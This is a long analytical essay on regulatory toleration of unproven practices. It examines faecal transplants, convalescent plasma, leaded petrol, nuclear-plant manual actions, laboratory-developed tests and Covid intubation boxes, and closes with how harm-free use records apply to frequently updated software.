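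There was already some good evidence for the treatment in January 2013, when van Nood and colleagues reported a Dutch randomised trial. The treatment cured 15 of 16 patients, two of them after a second infusion, while the antibiotic vancomycin alone cured 4 of 13. The researchers stopped the trial early because the difference was so large. But the trial was very small, and the patients knew which treatment they had received.

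Under American law, donor stool counts as a drug when a doctor uses it to treat *C. difficile* infection. A doctor who wanted to give an unapproved drug had to file an investigational new drug application, which brings the treatment under the FDA's research rules. Doctors and patients complained that this would make stool transplants too hard to get. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the FDA relaxed the requirement informally in June 2013 and then published a formal policy. The agency would not enforce the application requirement for infections that had resisted standard therapy if the doctor obtained informed consent.

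The use of stool transplants spread quickly. OpenBiome, a non-profit stool bank in Massachusetts, screened donors and shipped frozen stool to doctors without their own donor programmes. By late 2019 it had supplied 50,000 treatments to 1,200 hospitals and clinics. Its clinical director, Majdi Osman, said 98% of Americans lived within two hours' drive of a provider.

### The developer's complaint

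In March 2013, a few months before the FDA relaxed its rules, the Minnesota company Rebiotix applied to test its stool-based enema. At the agency's public hearing in November 2019, the company's chief executive, Lee Jones, told officials that their policy had been a hindrance. According to Healio's *FDA hears testimony on enforcement discretion of FMT for C. diff* (2019), she said that enrolment had fallen fourfold between the company's first trial and its most recent, and that only eight of 55 published studies of faecal transplants were randomised controlled trials. The Hospitalist, a newspaper for hospital doctors, quoted her as saying that enforcement discretion had delayed access to approved therapies "by over 2 years".

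Jones had an obvious commercial interest. If the FDA had shut down the stool banks, Rebiotix would have recruited patients more easily and faced fewer competitors once it had an approved product. But her enrolment claim can be roughly checked against an FDA briefing document (2022), which lists the sites, dates and enrolment of each of the company's trials. The last column below is calculated from those figures.

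| Trial began | Placebo group | Sites | People enrolled | Length | People per site per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2013 | No | 11 | 40 | 4 months | 10.8 |
| December 2014 | Yes | 21 | 150 | 11 months | 7.7 |
| October 2015 | No | 29 | 162 | 17 months | 4.0 |
| July 2017 | Yes | 44 | 320 | 36 months | 2.4 |
| July 2019 | No | 29 | 293 by April 2021 | 21 months | 5.9 |

The dates may include some follow-up as well as recruitment, so the rates are approximate. Still, the 2017 trial's rate was less than a quarter of the first trial's, which fits Jones's claim. The delay is also plausible, because at the pace of the 2014 trial, the 44 sites in the 2017 trial would have enrolled 320 people in about 11 months instead of three years.

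Showing that toleration caused the fall is harder. The policy was already in force when the first trial began, so if toleration was responsible, it would have to be through the later spread of stool banks. The first trial also gave everyone the real product, which makes recruitment easier. Between the two trials that had a placebo group, the fall is about threefold, which is still large, especially since the 2017 trial accepted people after one recurrence and the earlier one generally required two.

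The 2019 trial is the best evidence for Jones. It had no placebo group and recruited more than twice as fast per site as the 2017 trial, even though much of it took place during the Covid pandemic. This suggests that patients were avoiding placebos rather than research in general. But the 2019 trial also accepted people with other bowel diseases or weak immune systems, so it could draw on more patients.

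### From two trials to one

Rebiotix had planned two independent phase 3 trials, the large trials that usually come last before approval, of about 300 people each. It blamed enforcement discretion for slow recruitment to the first and expected the same problem with the second. It therefore proposed running only one and combining the results with those of its smaller 2014 trial. The FDA accepted the plan.

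To combine the two trials, the statisticians used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which assumes that two similar trials probably have similar, but not identical, success rates. The model gives the older trial more weight the more closely its results match those of the new one, which statisticians call "dynamic borrowing". If the results match closely, the older patients count almost as extra participants in the new trial, but otherwise the older results have little influence.

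The analysis gives a probability that the product is better than placebo, and the plan had two pass marks:

- Above about 99.93%, the result would count as strongly as two successful trials. That leaves a chance of about 1 in 1,500 that the product is no better than placebo.
- Above about 97.5%, it would count as one successful trial, leaving a chance of about 1 in 40.

The actual figure was 99.1%, or about 109 in 110, so the product met the lower threshold but not the higher one. The estimated success rate was about 71% with the product and 58% with placebo, a gain of 13 percentage points. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true gain under the model, was 2 to 24 points.

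The comparison group was valuable because more than half of the patients who received a placebo enema had no recurrence within eight weeks. They had all taken antibiotics beforehand, and some would have stayed well anyway. A doctor who gave the real product to everyone and saw 71% stay well might have credited the transplant for all of them. Lietzan notes that early reports from clinics gave cure rates as high as 100%. Those clinics used different preparations on different patients, so their results may have been better, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of the success came from the treatment.

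The FDA put the evidence to its outside advisers on 22 September 2022. Seventeen of them could vote, according to the transcript of FDA's *176th Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee (VRBPAC) Meeting* (2022). They voted 13 to 4 that the data supported the product's effectiveness and 12 to 4, with one abstention, that the data supported its safety. The agency approved the product that November under the name Rebyota.

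Trials were still possible under toleration. Another company, Seres, tested bacterial capsules against placebo in 182 people while the same policy was in force. Feuerstadt and colleagues (2022) reported that the infection returned in 12% of people who took the capsules and 40% of those who took the placebo, a much clearer result than Rebiotix obtained. The FDA approved the capsules in 2023, ten years after it began to tolerate transplants.

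### The reply from clinicians and OpenBiome

Supporters of the policy argued that most patients could not have joined a trial anyway. OpenBiome cited a study that found only 25% of patients eligible for a transplant would have qualified for the trials companies were then running. Other illnesses often ruled out the rest. Osman said that investigational drug applications were "insurmountable for most health centers", so a stricter rule would have cut off many patients outside large research hospitals.

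Amanda Kabage, who ran the donor programme at the University of Minnesota and had once needed a transplant herself, told the hearing that sicker patients would die if the policy ended. She also doubted that trials excluding these patients could show how the treatment would work for them. Christian John Lillis, who leads a *C. difficile* charity, estimated that wider access had probably prevented several thousand deaths, though no controlled study supports that figure.

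OpenBiome was not neutral either, since it supplied most of its stool under the policy. The most persuasive witness may have been Herbert DuPont, a Texas doctor who could see both effects at first hand because he gave transplants and was also running a trial for Rebiotix. He wanted the policy to continue because of the "incredible public health need", but said he was very worried about companies' ability to complete trials.

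Even the policy's supporters admitted that it had produced little evidence. Colleen Kelly of Brown University presented results from a national registry with one-month follow-up on 253 patients. OpenBiome alone had shipped about 200 treatments for every patient in that count. In a separate study, Kelly and her colleagues tried to follow up 533 patients treated since 2011. They reached 208 and learned that another 55 had died, none because of the transplant, leaving 270 with unknown outcomes. They reported lasting cures in 75%, but the patients they did not reach could have done better or worse.

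Kabage said that the FDA had missed an opportunity by not insisting on data. Officials at the hearing replied that they could not require data collection under an enforcement policy. It isn't obvious why, since the same policy already required doctors to obtain consent. Suppliers could have required it themselves, as Minnesota's programme did by refusing to provide stool to doctors who would not take part in its registry. A registry would have revealed rare harms much faster, though it can't replace a randomised trial.

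### Infections and the end of toleration for stool banks

In June 2019 the FDA warned that fecal transplants could transmit drug-resistant bacteria. Two patients had developed bloodstream infections with drug-resistant *E. coli* after receiving stool from the same donor, and one died, according to the review *Intestinal colonization with multidrug-resistant Enterobacterales*. The Hospitalist reported that some people blamed the death on the loose policy.

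That criticism was largely mistaken. DeFilipp and colleagues, who described the two cases in 2019, wrote that both patients had received their transplants in clinical trials. The donor screening therefore failed in research, where the FDA's rules applied in full. Restricting a practice to studies can limit how many people a mistake affects, but it does not prevent mistakes.

The next warning came in March 2020, when the FDA learned that six patients had developed infections with harmful strains of *E. coli* after receiving one stool bank's product. The agency suspected that the product had caused the infections. A bank can send stool from a single donor to hospitals across the country, so one contaminated donation may infect many people.

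In its *Enforcement Policy Regarding Investigational New Drug Requirements for Use of Fecal Microbiota* (2022), the FDA gave this reason for excluding stool banks. Since then, a bank that distributes stool has needed an investigational new drug application. Doctors can still use stool from a donor whose screening they arranged, and a hospital laboratory preparing stool for its own patients does not count as a bank. The doctor must tell the patient that the treatment is investigational and explain its foreseeable risks. The FDA asks doctors to report suspected side effects but does not require it.

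The final policy came out in the same month as Rebyota's approval, so it removed the company's main rivals just as the company was ready to sell. The timing looks suspicious, but the FDA had first proposed excluding stool banks in March 2016, long before it had a product to approve, and the risk from shared donors is real. The exclusion could not help with Rebyota's own trials, because they were already over.

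### Convalescent plasma in America and Britain

The Covid pandemic provided a more direct comparison. In spring 2020, doctors hoped to help patients by giving them plasma, the liquid part of blood, from people who had recovered and carried antibodies against the virus. The theory was reasonable, and doctors had used such plasma against other diseases for a century, but nobody knew whether it worked against Covid.

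In April 2020 the FDA allowed a national programme led by the Mayo Clinic to supply plasma to people in hospital with severe Covid or at high risk of it. Senefeld and colleagues (2021) report that more than 94,000 patients received it by the end of August. The programme collected safety data but had no untreated comparison group. This conditional permission went beyond toleration, but it had the same effect on the incentive to join a trial.

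Lacking a comparison group, researchers compared patients who received plasma with many antibodies to patients who received plasma with few. Among the 3,082 patients studied by Joyner and colleagues (2021), 22% of those who received the strongest plasma died within 30 days, compared with 30% of those who received the weakest. Doctors usually did not know how strong a unit was, so this was better than comparing treated patients with patients whose doctors had chosen not to treat them. But even a perfect comparison of this kind can't show that plasma is better than no plasma, because the weakest plasma might have done harm.

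The FDA went further in August 2020 and authorised plasma for emergency use. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said at the announcement that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 patients. He had misread a relative difference between two treated groups, which had roughly 9 and 14 deaths per 100 patients, and he corrected himself the next day.

British officials kept plasma almost entirely inside randomised trials. The largest was RECOVERY, which was already testing other Covid treatments in hospitals across the country. Between 28 May 2020 and 15 January 2021 it assigned 11,558 patients at random to receive plasma or usual care alone. The RECOVERY Collaborative Group (2021) reported the results:

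| | Plasma | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,795 | 5,763 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 1,399 (24%) | 1,408 (24%) |

The ratio of the two death rates was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.07). Plasma could still have reduced deaths slightly, but not by the large amounts its supporters had hoped for. By the end of August, the American programme had treated about eight times as many patients as RECOVERY enrolled in its plasma comparison, but it could not show whether plasma reduced deaths.

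American researchers also ran randomised trials of plasma, but they struggled to enrol patients as quickly as Britain's RECOVERY trial. One of the larger American trials took about 11 months to enrol 941 hospital patients (Ortigoza et al., 2022). Easy access to plasma outside trials probably slowed enrolment, but Britain also had a single national health service, and its doctors could enrol a patient in RECOVERY in a few minutes. An American ban on plasma outside trials would not have reproduced those conditions, so it would not have led to a trial like RECOVERY.

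RECOVERY also tested plasma only in hospital patients, so it left open whether plasma helps people who are less ill. Sullivan and colleagues (2022) tested plasma with many antibodies in Americans who had caught Covid but were not in hospital. Of those who received it, 2.9% later went into hospital, compared with 6.3% of those who received ordinary plasma. The Mayo programme had covered only hospital patients, so people at home had little chance of getting plasma without joining a trial. The trial's success fits the case for allowing unproven practices only in research, but one trial is weak evidence for it.

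The American policy may not have done much harm to American patients. Serious transfusion reactions were rare, and in the worked example a nearly harmless practice is worth tolerating even without evidence. But Americans learned relatively soon that plasma did little for most hospital patients largely because British patients had agreed to have their treatment assigned at random. If every country had offered plasma as freely as the United States did, doctors might have kept giving it for much longer without knowing how little it helped.

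### Access for people who cannot join a trial

The Dutch trial had already made it likely that faecal transplants worked, and patients with repeated infections had few alternatives. When a practice is that likely to work, toleration can do better than a study-only rule in the worked example, even if the evidence arrives years late. Plasma had no comparable trial behind it, and RECOVERY tested it within eight months, so there was much less to gain from early access. Neither case shows how many people lived or died because of the policy, since nobody knows what would have happened under the other policy.

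Officials could also avoid part of the conflict by giving open access only to people who can't join a trial. If OpenBiome's figure of 25% is right, then out of 1,000 people who needed a transplant, 750 could have had one without taking any participants from the companies' trials. The other 250 would have had to enrol, but those given a placebo might still have been treated later. In the Rebiotix trials with a placebo group, patients whose infection returned could then have the real product.

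The FDA already has a rule like this. Under its "expanded access" regulations, seriously ill people can receive an investigational drug outside a trial only if this will not interfere with the trials needed for approval. The rule is hard to enforce. A doctor who wants to help a patient has a strong incentive to decide that the patient doesn't qualify for the trial, and officials under public pressure have little reason to check. The Mayo Clinic's plasma programme was an expanded access programme, so the rule against interfering with trials applied to it from the start.

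## Whether toleration ends when the evidence arrives

A tolerated practice can stay in use for decades after someone has shown it to be harmful. The worked comparison between toleration and a study-only rule was based on the assumption that people would stop using a harmful practice once the evidence arrived. *Entrenchment* is the process by which a tolerated practice becomes hard to withdraw because people, firms or law have come to depend on it.

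### How a practice becomes hard to withdraw

Users of a practice train staff for it, buy equipment and let the alternatives lapse. But growth in the number of users doesn't by itself explain entrenchment, because the harm from a bad practice grows too. If every laboratory that uses a bad test does $2 million of harm and would have to spend $1 million to stop, stopping is as worthwhile with 1,000 laboratories as with ten. The number of laboratories does affect who argues about stopping. A thousand laboratories have a trade association and lawyers, and each knows what it would lose. The patients who would gain are scattered, and most don't know that a test has harmed them.

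Toleration also seldom makes anyone responsible for finding out whether the practice works. Suppliers, like those of unapproved drugs, have little reason to pay for a study, and the agency has other uses for its money.

Toleration should in principle be easier to end than approval, because an agency that never endorsed a practice has no endorsement to retract. But an agency that acts after tolerating a practice for 20 years must explain why it waited, and critics will accuse it of either ignoring a danger all that time or inventing one now.

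Long inaction can also affect the law. American courts generally hold that an agency does not lose a power by leaving it unused, but they are suspicious when an agency claims to have found a large new power in an old statute. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), the Supreme Court said it usually greets such claims "with a measure of skepticism". Legislators may also assume that a practice they have known about for decades is lawful, and write later statutes around it.

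### Leaded petrol

Officials allowed leaded petrol provisionally and asked for more research, which makes it a useful comparison even though it was a hazardous product rather than a safety practice. Refiners added tetraethyl lead to stop engines from knocking.

In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the lead additive used in petrol at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey, some of them after violent hallucinations. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and its maker suspended sales in May 1925. The US Surgeon General then appointed a committee of seven experts. The historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz recount that the committee spent about seven months studying 252 drivers and garage workers in Ohio, only some of whom had worked with leaded petrol.

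In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good grounds for a ban, provided that proper regulations controlled distribution and use. It also warned that wider use or longer exposure might cause chronic disease that such a short study could not detect. It wanted the government to continue the research with money from Congress.

The Public Health Service did not continue the research. For about four decades, most of it came from Robert Kehoe, the medical adviser to the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the lead additive. Industry paid for his laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe argued that people naturally carry some lead and that it does no harm below a threshold of 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. In 1959, when the industry wanted to raise the lead content of petrol by a third, a Public Health Service committee regretted that nobody in the Service had done the studies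 recommended in 1926. Because the committee lacked evidence of harm, it did not object to the increase.

In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson challenged Kehoe's starting point. He estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people would naturally, so the "normal" people in earlier studies were already contaminated.

The Environmental Protection Agency issued its first health-based limits on lead in petrol in 1973, and a federal appeals court upheld them in 1976. Annest and colleagues (1983) showed that average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline in the use of lead in petrol. This finding greatly strengthened the case for withdrawal, and by 1986 the agency had cut the permitted amount of lead by about 90%. The ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996, almost exactly 70 years after the committee's report.

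Health evidence was only part of the reason. Lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers began fitting in the 1970s to meet limits on other pollutants. Most filling stations therefore had to offer unleaded petrol from July 1974, regardless of what people believed about blood lead. The case is also an imperfect example of toleration, because the Surgeon General could not ban the product himself. States and cities could, but they relied on his committee and dropped their bans.

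### Manual actions in nuclear plants

On 22 March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to electrical cables. The fire burned for seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables, over 600 of them important to safety. In 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded with detailed rules. If two sets of equipment that could each shut down the reactor safely were in the same area, the plant had to protect one of them in one of three ways:

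- a barrier able to withstand fire for three hours
- a barrier able to withstand fire for one hour, plus fire detectors and automatic sprinklers or similar equipment
- more than 20 feet of space with nothing combustible in it, plus the same detectors and sprinklers

Many plants instead relied on "operator manual actions". For instance, if a fire disabled the cables to a valve, a worker would turn the valve by hand. The NRC had approved many of these actions through formal exemptions. The ones it had not approved are the unproven safety practice here, since nobody had shown that workers could do them reliably during a fire.

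The fullest account of the use of manual actions is *Nuclear Safety* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Some plants had used manual actions since the rules took effect in 1981, but most that used them began in the mid-1990s, after Thermo-Lag, a widely used material for wrapping cables, had failed fire tests. The NRC's inspector general also found in 1992 that the agency and plants had accepted falsified test results for Thermo-Lag.

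Nobody knew how many unapproved actions there were, because the NRC did not require plants to report them and kept no central list. GAO's examples come from visits to ten of the country's 65 sites, and those ten may not be typical. One site relied on 584 manual actions, all approved. Another relied on more than 20 that workers would have to complete within 25 minutes of a fire. Some plant officials said the NRC had approved actions orally but not in writing, while others had copied actions that the agency had approved for similar situations. NRC officials told GAO that inspectors may have let unapproved actions pass because they thought the actions were safe.

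Temporary measures also lasted a long time. Plants can post "fire watches", in which staff look out for fires, until they fix a defect. GAO found that staff at one plant had kept up fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals.

The plants' safety record was of little help in judging the practice. Plants reported 125 fires between 1995 and 2007, and none of them threatened safe shutdown. By a common rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the upper limit for its true rate is about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. So the record is compatible with up to 2.4% of fires threatening safe shutdown. The real uncertainty is greater, because many of the fires broke out in places that did not matter for shutdown or when the reactor was already off.

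### How the NRC ended its discretion

In March 1998 the NRC told its staff to hold back enforcement for a group of fire-protection faults that included most manual actions. Plants had to admit the violation, take prompt temporary precautions and make a permanent correction, with no deadline beyond "a reasonable time".

In 2005 the NRC proposed to legalise manual actions if they were reliable and the area had fire detectors and automatic sprinklers. It also proposed a safety margin of two, so workers would need at least 20 minutes for a ten-minute task. Plant operators called the margin arbitrary and said the sprinklers would cost a great deal without making plants clearly safer. Public interest groups preferred the original rules. The NRC dropped the proposal in a Federal Register notice of 6 March 2006, *Fire Protection Program-Post-Fire Operator Manual Actions*, and gave plants up to three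 years to correct their violations.

This deadline worked better than "a reasonable time". On 6 March 2009, the day the discretion expired, NRC project manager Marlayna Vaaler sent colleagues a list of nine plants that had seemed likely to need exemptions or licence changes. She reported in *Plants submitting fire protection OMA exemption requests to extend enforcement discretion* (2009) that the agency had already granted one plant an exemption and that several others had recently filed requests. One plant planned to ask for more time, which the policy did not allow, and the NRC's regional office was following up with inspection and, where appropriate, enforcement.

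But a plant could meet the deadline without stopping its manual actions. It could defend them in writing and request to make them permanent, and it kept its protection from enforcement while the NRC reviewed the request.

Plants could also avoid the old rules altogether by choosing a "risk-informed" alternative, which the NRC had offered since 2004. Under it, a plant calculates where fires are most dangerous and concentrates protection there. Plants that chose it received a separate period of enforcement discretion. The NRC's *Interim Enforcement Policy for Certain Fire Protection Issues* (2011) records that the agency lengthened this period from two years to three in 2006 and granted more time in 2008 so that plants could learn from a pilot scheme. By May 2019, according to the NRC, 43 of the 46 reactors that had committed to the alternative had their new licence terms. Browns Ferry, where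 the original fire took place, received its licence amendment on 28 October 2015, more than 40 years after the fire, according to the NRC's *List of NFPA 805 Plant Status'*.

GAO had also recommended a time limit on temporary precautions. The status notes published with GAO's *Nuclear Safety* say that the NRC in essence disagreed. The agency conceded that long-term use was "less than ideal" but argued that plants had enough other layers of protection. GAO's follow-up report, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012), found that the number of plant areas relying on precautions more than 18 months old had risen in the second half of 2011. NRC officials thought the number rose because plants were working on a different problem with short circuits, but they had not checked.

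Some plants installed new equipment, and a manual action that passes a serious review may deserve to continue. Whether the reviews were serious enough is disputed. Raymond Gallucci, a retired engineer, claims in *Risk-Deformed Regulation* (2018) that "compromises and manipulations" lay behind the apparent success of the new approach. Experts GAO consulted in 2008 were less harsh, but warned that data on serious fires were scarce and that human error during a fire was hard to model.

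### Laboratory-developed tests

A laboratory-developed test is a medical test that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses, such as a hospital's own genetic test for cancer risk. Doctors use these tests to avoid missing a disease or treating one the patient doesn't have. A bad test can make both mistakes more likely, so an unproven test is fairly similar to an unvalidated safety practice.

Congress gave the FDA broad power over medical devices in 1976. The agency came to hold that laboratories' own tests were devices, but it generally did not enforce device requirements against them, just as it did not regulate much early medical software. It did not publicly claim authority over the tests until 1992, after laboratories had used them for 16 years without hearing that a requirement existed.

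Laboratories did not have to prove to the FDA that their tests worked. Under a separate 1988 law, inspectors check whether a laboratory measures what it claims to measure, such as a particular mutation, but not whether the result is useful for assessing the patient's health. The other evidence was mixed. In 2015 the FDA published 20 case studies of tests that it believed had harmed patients or could do so, but these examples can't show how common such tests are. Kim and colleagues (2018) found that FDA-approved tests and laboratories' own tests were both right more than 97% of the time when checking for three cancer mutations. Those mutations were well understood, and the study did not cover more speculative tests.

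Laboratories in the 1970s mostly ran simple tests for local patients, but companies later began to sell complex genetic tests nationwide. The FDA estimated that about 1,200 laboratories offered roughly 80,000 tests they had developed themselves. It proposed stricter oversight in 2014 and shelved the plan after the 2016 election. Congress then considered a compromise bill for several years but did not pass it.

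On 6 May 2024 the FDA published a final rule that would have phased out its enforcement discretion over four years. But the agency intended to exempt tests already on the market from premarket review and most quality requirements as long as laboratories did not change them significantly, partly because patients and doctors relied on them. New tests would therefore have had to meet a higher standard than unreviewed tests already in use.

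Laboratory groups sued, and on 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan of a federal court in Texas struck down the whole rule (Gonzalez, 2025, *Federal District Court Vacates FDA's Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule*). He found that the FDA had no statutory authority to regulate these tests as devices. According to Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025), he relied on *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that requires judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies. The government did not appeal, and the FDA restored the old wording of its regulations that September.

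The challengers used the FDA's long restraint as an argument against the agency. According to AAB, a laboratory trade association, a coalition of laboratory groups told the court it was implausible that the whole industry had been "operating in flagrant violation of federal law for decades". In theory the requirements had been in force all along, but after 48 years many people found it hard to believe they had ever existed.

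The judge's decision concerned what the statute authorises, so the FDA might have lost even if it had acted sooner. But waiting probably hurt its chances. From 1984 until 2024 courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and a judge in the 1990s might well have sided with the FDA. The FDA had intended to end its toleration by regulating the tests, but toleration ended because the court left the agency with no power over them that it could choose not to use.

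### Boxes for intubating Covid patients

When a doctor pushes a tube into a patient's windpipe to connect a ventilator, the patient may cough virus into the doctor's face. In March 2020 a Taiwanese anaesthetist, Hsien-Yung Lai, shared a design for a clear plastic box that covers the patient's head and has two holes for the doctor's arms. Hospitals around the world copied it. In an early test that seemed encouraging, Canelli and colleagues (2020) burst a balloon of fluorescent dye in a manikin's throat to imitate a cough, and the box kept the dye off almost everything except the doctor's gloves and forearms. But the dye showed only where large drops landed, so the test didn't track fine airborne particles.

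On 1 May 2020 the FDA issued an emergency use authorisation for these boxes. It covered every manufacturer that met the conditions, without individual applications. The agency had concluded that the boxes "may be effective" as extra protection on top of masks and gowns. Manufacturers had to report harmful incidents and state in their advertising that the FDA had not cleared or approved the product. This conditional permission was closer to endorsement than the other three cases.

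Two simulation studies then raised doubts about the boxes. Begley and colleagues (2020) asked 12 specialist anaesthetists to each intubate a manikin once without a box, once with an early box and once with a newer design.

| | No box | Early box | Newer box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to intubate | 42.9 seconds | 82.1 seconds | 52.4 seconds |
| Success at first attempt | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

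Fourteen of the 24 intubations with a box took more than a minute, while none of those without a box did. Delay is dangerous because patients with severe Covid can run short of oxygen very quickly. The early box also damaged or displaced the anaesthetists' protective equipment once, and the newer one did so seven times.

Simpson and colleagues (2020) tested whether the boxes kept airborne particles away from the doctor. They sprayed a fine salt-water mist to stand in for the patient's breath and counted particles at the height of the doctor's head. After five minutes, the counts of 1, 2.5 and 5 micron particles were significantly higher with the ordinary box than with no protection, and the count rose markedly when the simulated patient coughed. But a sealed box with suction reduced the doctor's exposure to all but the largest of these particles.

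The FDA cited both studies when it revoked the authorisation on 20 August 2020, 111 days after issuing it. It noted that particles could escape through the armholes towards the doctor's face. Manufacturers could no longer legally ship boxes under the general authorisation, but the agency would still consider individual requests.

The evidence was thin. Both studies used simulated patients, one had only 12 participants, and neither could show whether doctors who used the boxes caught Covid more often. The FDA called the findings preliminary. But the law required only that it still be reasonable to believe that the boxes might work and that their benefits outweighed their risks. Because the boxes had been authorized on little evidence, preliminary findings were enough to end the authorization.

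Hospitals also had little to lose from the withdrawal. The boxes were simple pieces of plastic, and doctors already had the masks and gowns they would rely on afterwards. No large industry had grown up around the boxes in less than four months. Still, the revocation does not prove that hospitals stopped using them. Many hospitals had made their own boxes, and the FDA's letter did not set up any check on whether they had stopped.

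### What separated the quick withdrawal from the slow ones

| Case | Who was to gather evidence | Deadline | Speed of measurement | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | The government, on the committee's advice; industry did most of it | None | Decades | Unleaded petrol, at first costlier | Health limits from 1973, road ban in 1996 |
| Manual actions in nuclear plants | Plant operators | None until 2006, then March 2009 | Very slow, because serious fires are rare | Fire barriers, often expensive | Approval, new equipment or a switch to other rules |
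| Laboratory-developed tests | Each laboratory, with no duty to show the FDA | None until the 2024 rule | Varies by test | Approved tests for some conditions | A court struck down the FDA's rule in 2025 |
| Intubation boxes | Manufacturers had to report harm; outside researchers ran the tests | End of the emergency declaration | Minutes per simulation | Masks and gowns already in use | FDA revoked permission after 111 days |

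Naming someone to gather evidence seems to matter less than one might expect. The FDA's authorisation did not require anyone to run the simulations that ended it, but Australian hospital researchers ran them anyway because they needed only a room, a manikin and willing colleagues. Researchers are much less likely to volunteer for a study that takes years, as one on low-level lead poisoning would have. Naming an independent researcher is therefore most useful where measurement is slow. In the leaded petrol case, the committee named the right researcher, but Congress provided no money and the work fell to a scientist funded by the industry.

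The authorisation for the boxes would have lapsed with the emergency, but the FDA withdrew it long before then, so the expiry date can't explain the quick withdrawal. An expiry date matters more when nobody is in a hurry, because it makes the users of a practice justify continuing it, rather than leaving its opponents to persuade the agency to end it. This is roughly what happened at the nuclear plants, where many violations remained after eight years of "a reasonable time" and the paperwork came in once a fixed date was set.

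Expiry dates can also end useful practices. Insite's exemption from drug law had one, so a hostile government could let the exemption run out despite fairly encouraging evidence. An expiry date works best if officials say beforehand what evidence would justify renewal.

The legal form of the FDA's permission explains at most part of the quick withdrawal. An emergency authorisation comes with a written standard, and the agency can revoke it when a product no longer meets that standard. The FDA also acted quickly on hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug. It authorised the drug for Covid on 28 March 2020 and revoked the authorisation on 15 June, although President Trump had promoted it. But convalescent plasma had an emergency authorisation too, and the FDA narrowed it in stages rather than revoking it after the RECOVERY trial found no benefit for most hospital patients. Plasma still had a plausible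 use in people with weak immune systems, who had few alternatives.

The features in the table also tend to occur together, so four cases can't show how much each one contributes. A cheap plastic box, for example, is quick to test and easy to replace. Cheap substitutes probably matter most, because even with conclusive evidence, a plant or a hospital still has to work out what to do the next morning. Regulators can't always supply a substitute, but they can ask users to keep the old method available, which is far cheaper in the first year of toleration than in the twentieth.

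## How far toleration works for software

Software rarely stays the same for even a few months, whereas the plastic intubation box that the FDA stopped authorising in August 2020 was much the same object it had allowed in May. A company can change its program every week without the permission that a drug maker usually needs to change its drug. Upstart, for example, gave up its no-action letter so that it could change its lending model faster.

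Software also reaches its users faster than medicine does. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to its program for protecting computers from attacks. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals and airports. CrowdStrike withdrew it within 80 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. A contaminated batch of medicine can also hurt many people, but patients take it over days or weeks, so doctors may notice the first injuries in time to protect other patients.

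The software's maker also usually holds the data on its use. James Jurin could ask any surgeon in England how his inoculated patients had fared, but an outsider who wants to know how often a program fails has to ask the company that sells it. The people harmed may not have chosen the software, either. The argument that people may accept risks to themselves doesn't cover a pedestrian hit by a car that was steering itself, just as it doesn't cover a neighbour who catches smallpox from an inoculated patient.

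Some of these differences favour toleration. A company can withdraw a bad feature overnight, and its logs can cover every user, whereas doctors lost track of half the patients in one study of faecal transplants. It can also run a randomised trial at almost no cost by giving an update to a random half of its customers and comparing the two halves. But regulators benefit only if the company runs the trial and shares the results.

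### What harm-free use can prove

The 3/*n* rule of thumb for fires at nuclear plants also applies to software. If each use of a program has the same small chance *p* of causing harm, the chance that *n* uses in a row cause none is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*.

To support a claim that the harm rate is below one in 100,000, a maker therefore needs about 300,000 harm-free uses. A product with 50,000 uses a month would get there in six months if nobody changed it. (A single harmful use along the way would raise the requirement to about 474,000 uses, or nine and a half months.)

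If the maker changes the product every month and each version needs its own safety record, no version has more than 50,000 uses. The lowest upper bound on the rate of harm that anyone can support is then 3/50,000, or about one in 17,000. After five years the product might have three million harm-free uses, but the bound for the current version would still be about one in 17,000.

A month of use is also a poor test of whether an update made things worse. If the true rate of harm is one in 100,000, a month passes without harm 61% of the time, and if an update doubles that rate, this still happens 37% of the time.

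### When evidence carries over to the next version

The obvious reply is that most updates change very little. If a company moves a button, it would be silly to throw away five years of records. Suppose instead that the maker keeps a fixed share of its accumulated evidence at each monthly update and discards the rest. The total then levels off at 50,000 divided by the share discarded:

| Share of evidence kept at each update | Uses that effectively count | Best bound on the harm rate |
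|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 50% | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 80% | 250,000 | 1 in 83,000 |
| 90% | 500,000 | 1 in 167,000 |

The maker needs to keep about 83% to support one in 100,000. Nobody can tell from the harm-free record whether 83% is the right figure, because a slightly worse version would probably also go a month without causing harm. To justify the figure, the maker needs, at a minimum, an exact record of what changed and tests that run the old and new versions on the same inputs. The users and the setting also have to stay the same. Counting events that are more common than injuries, such as near misses, helps because a month is long enough to show a change in them.

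The Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, is an example of software whose good safety record did not carry over to a new machine. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner (1993) reconstructed the case in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. The manufacturer reused software from earlier models but removed hardware that had independently stopped the beam when something went wrong. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and at least three died from them. One of the software faults also existed in the previous model, the Therac-20, but there it had only blown fuses, so that machine's good record depended on its hardware as well as its software.

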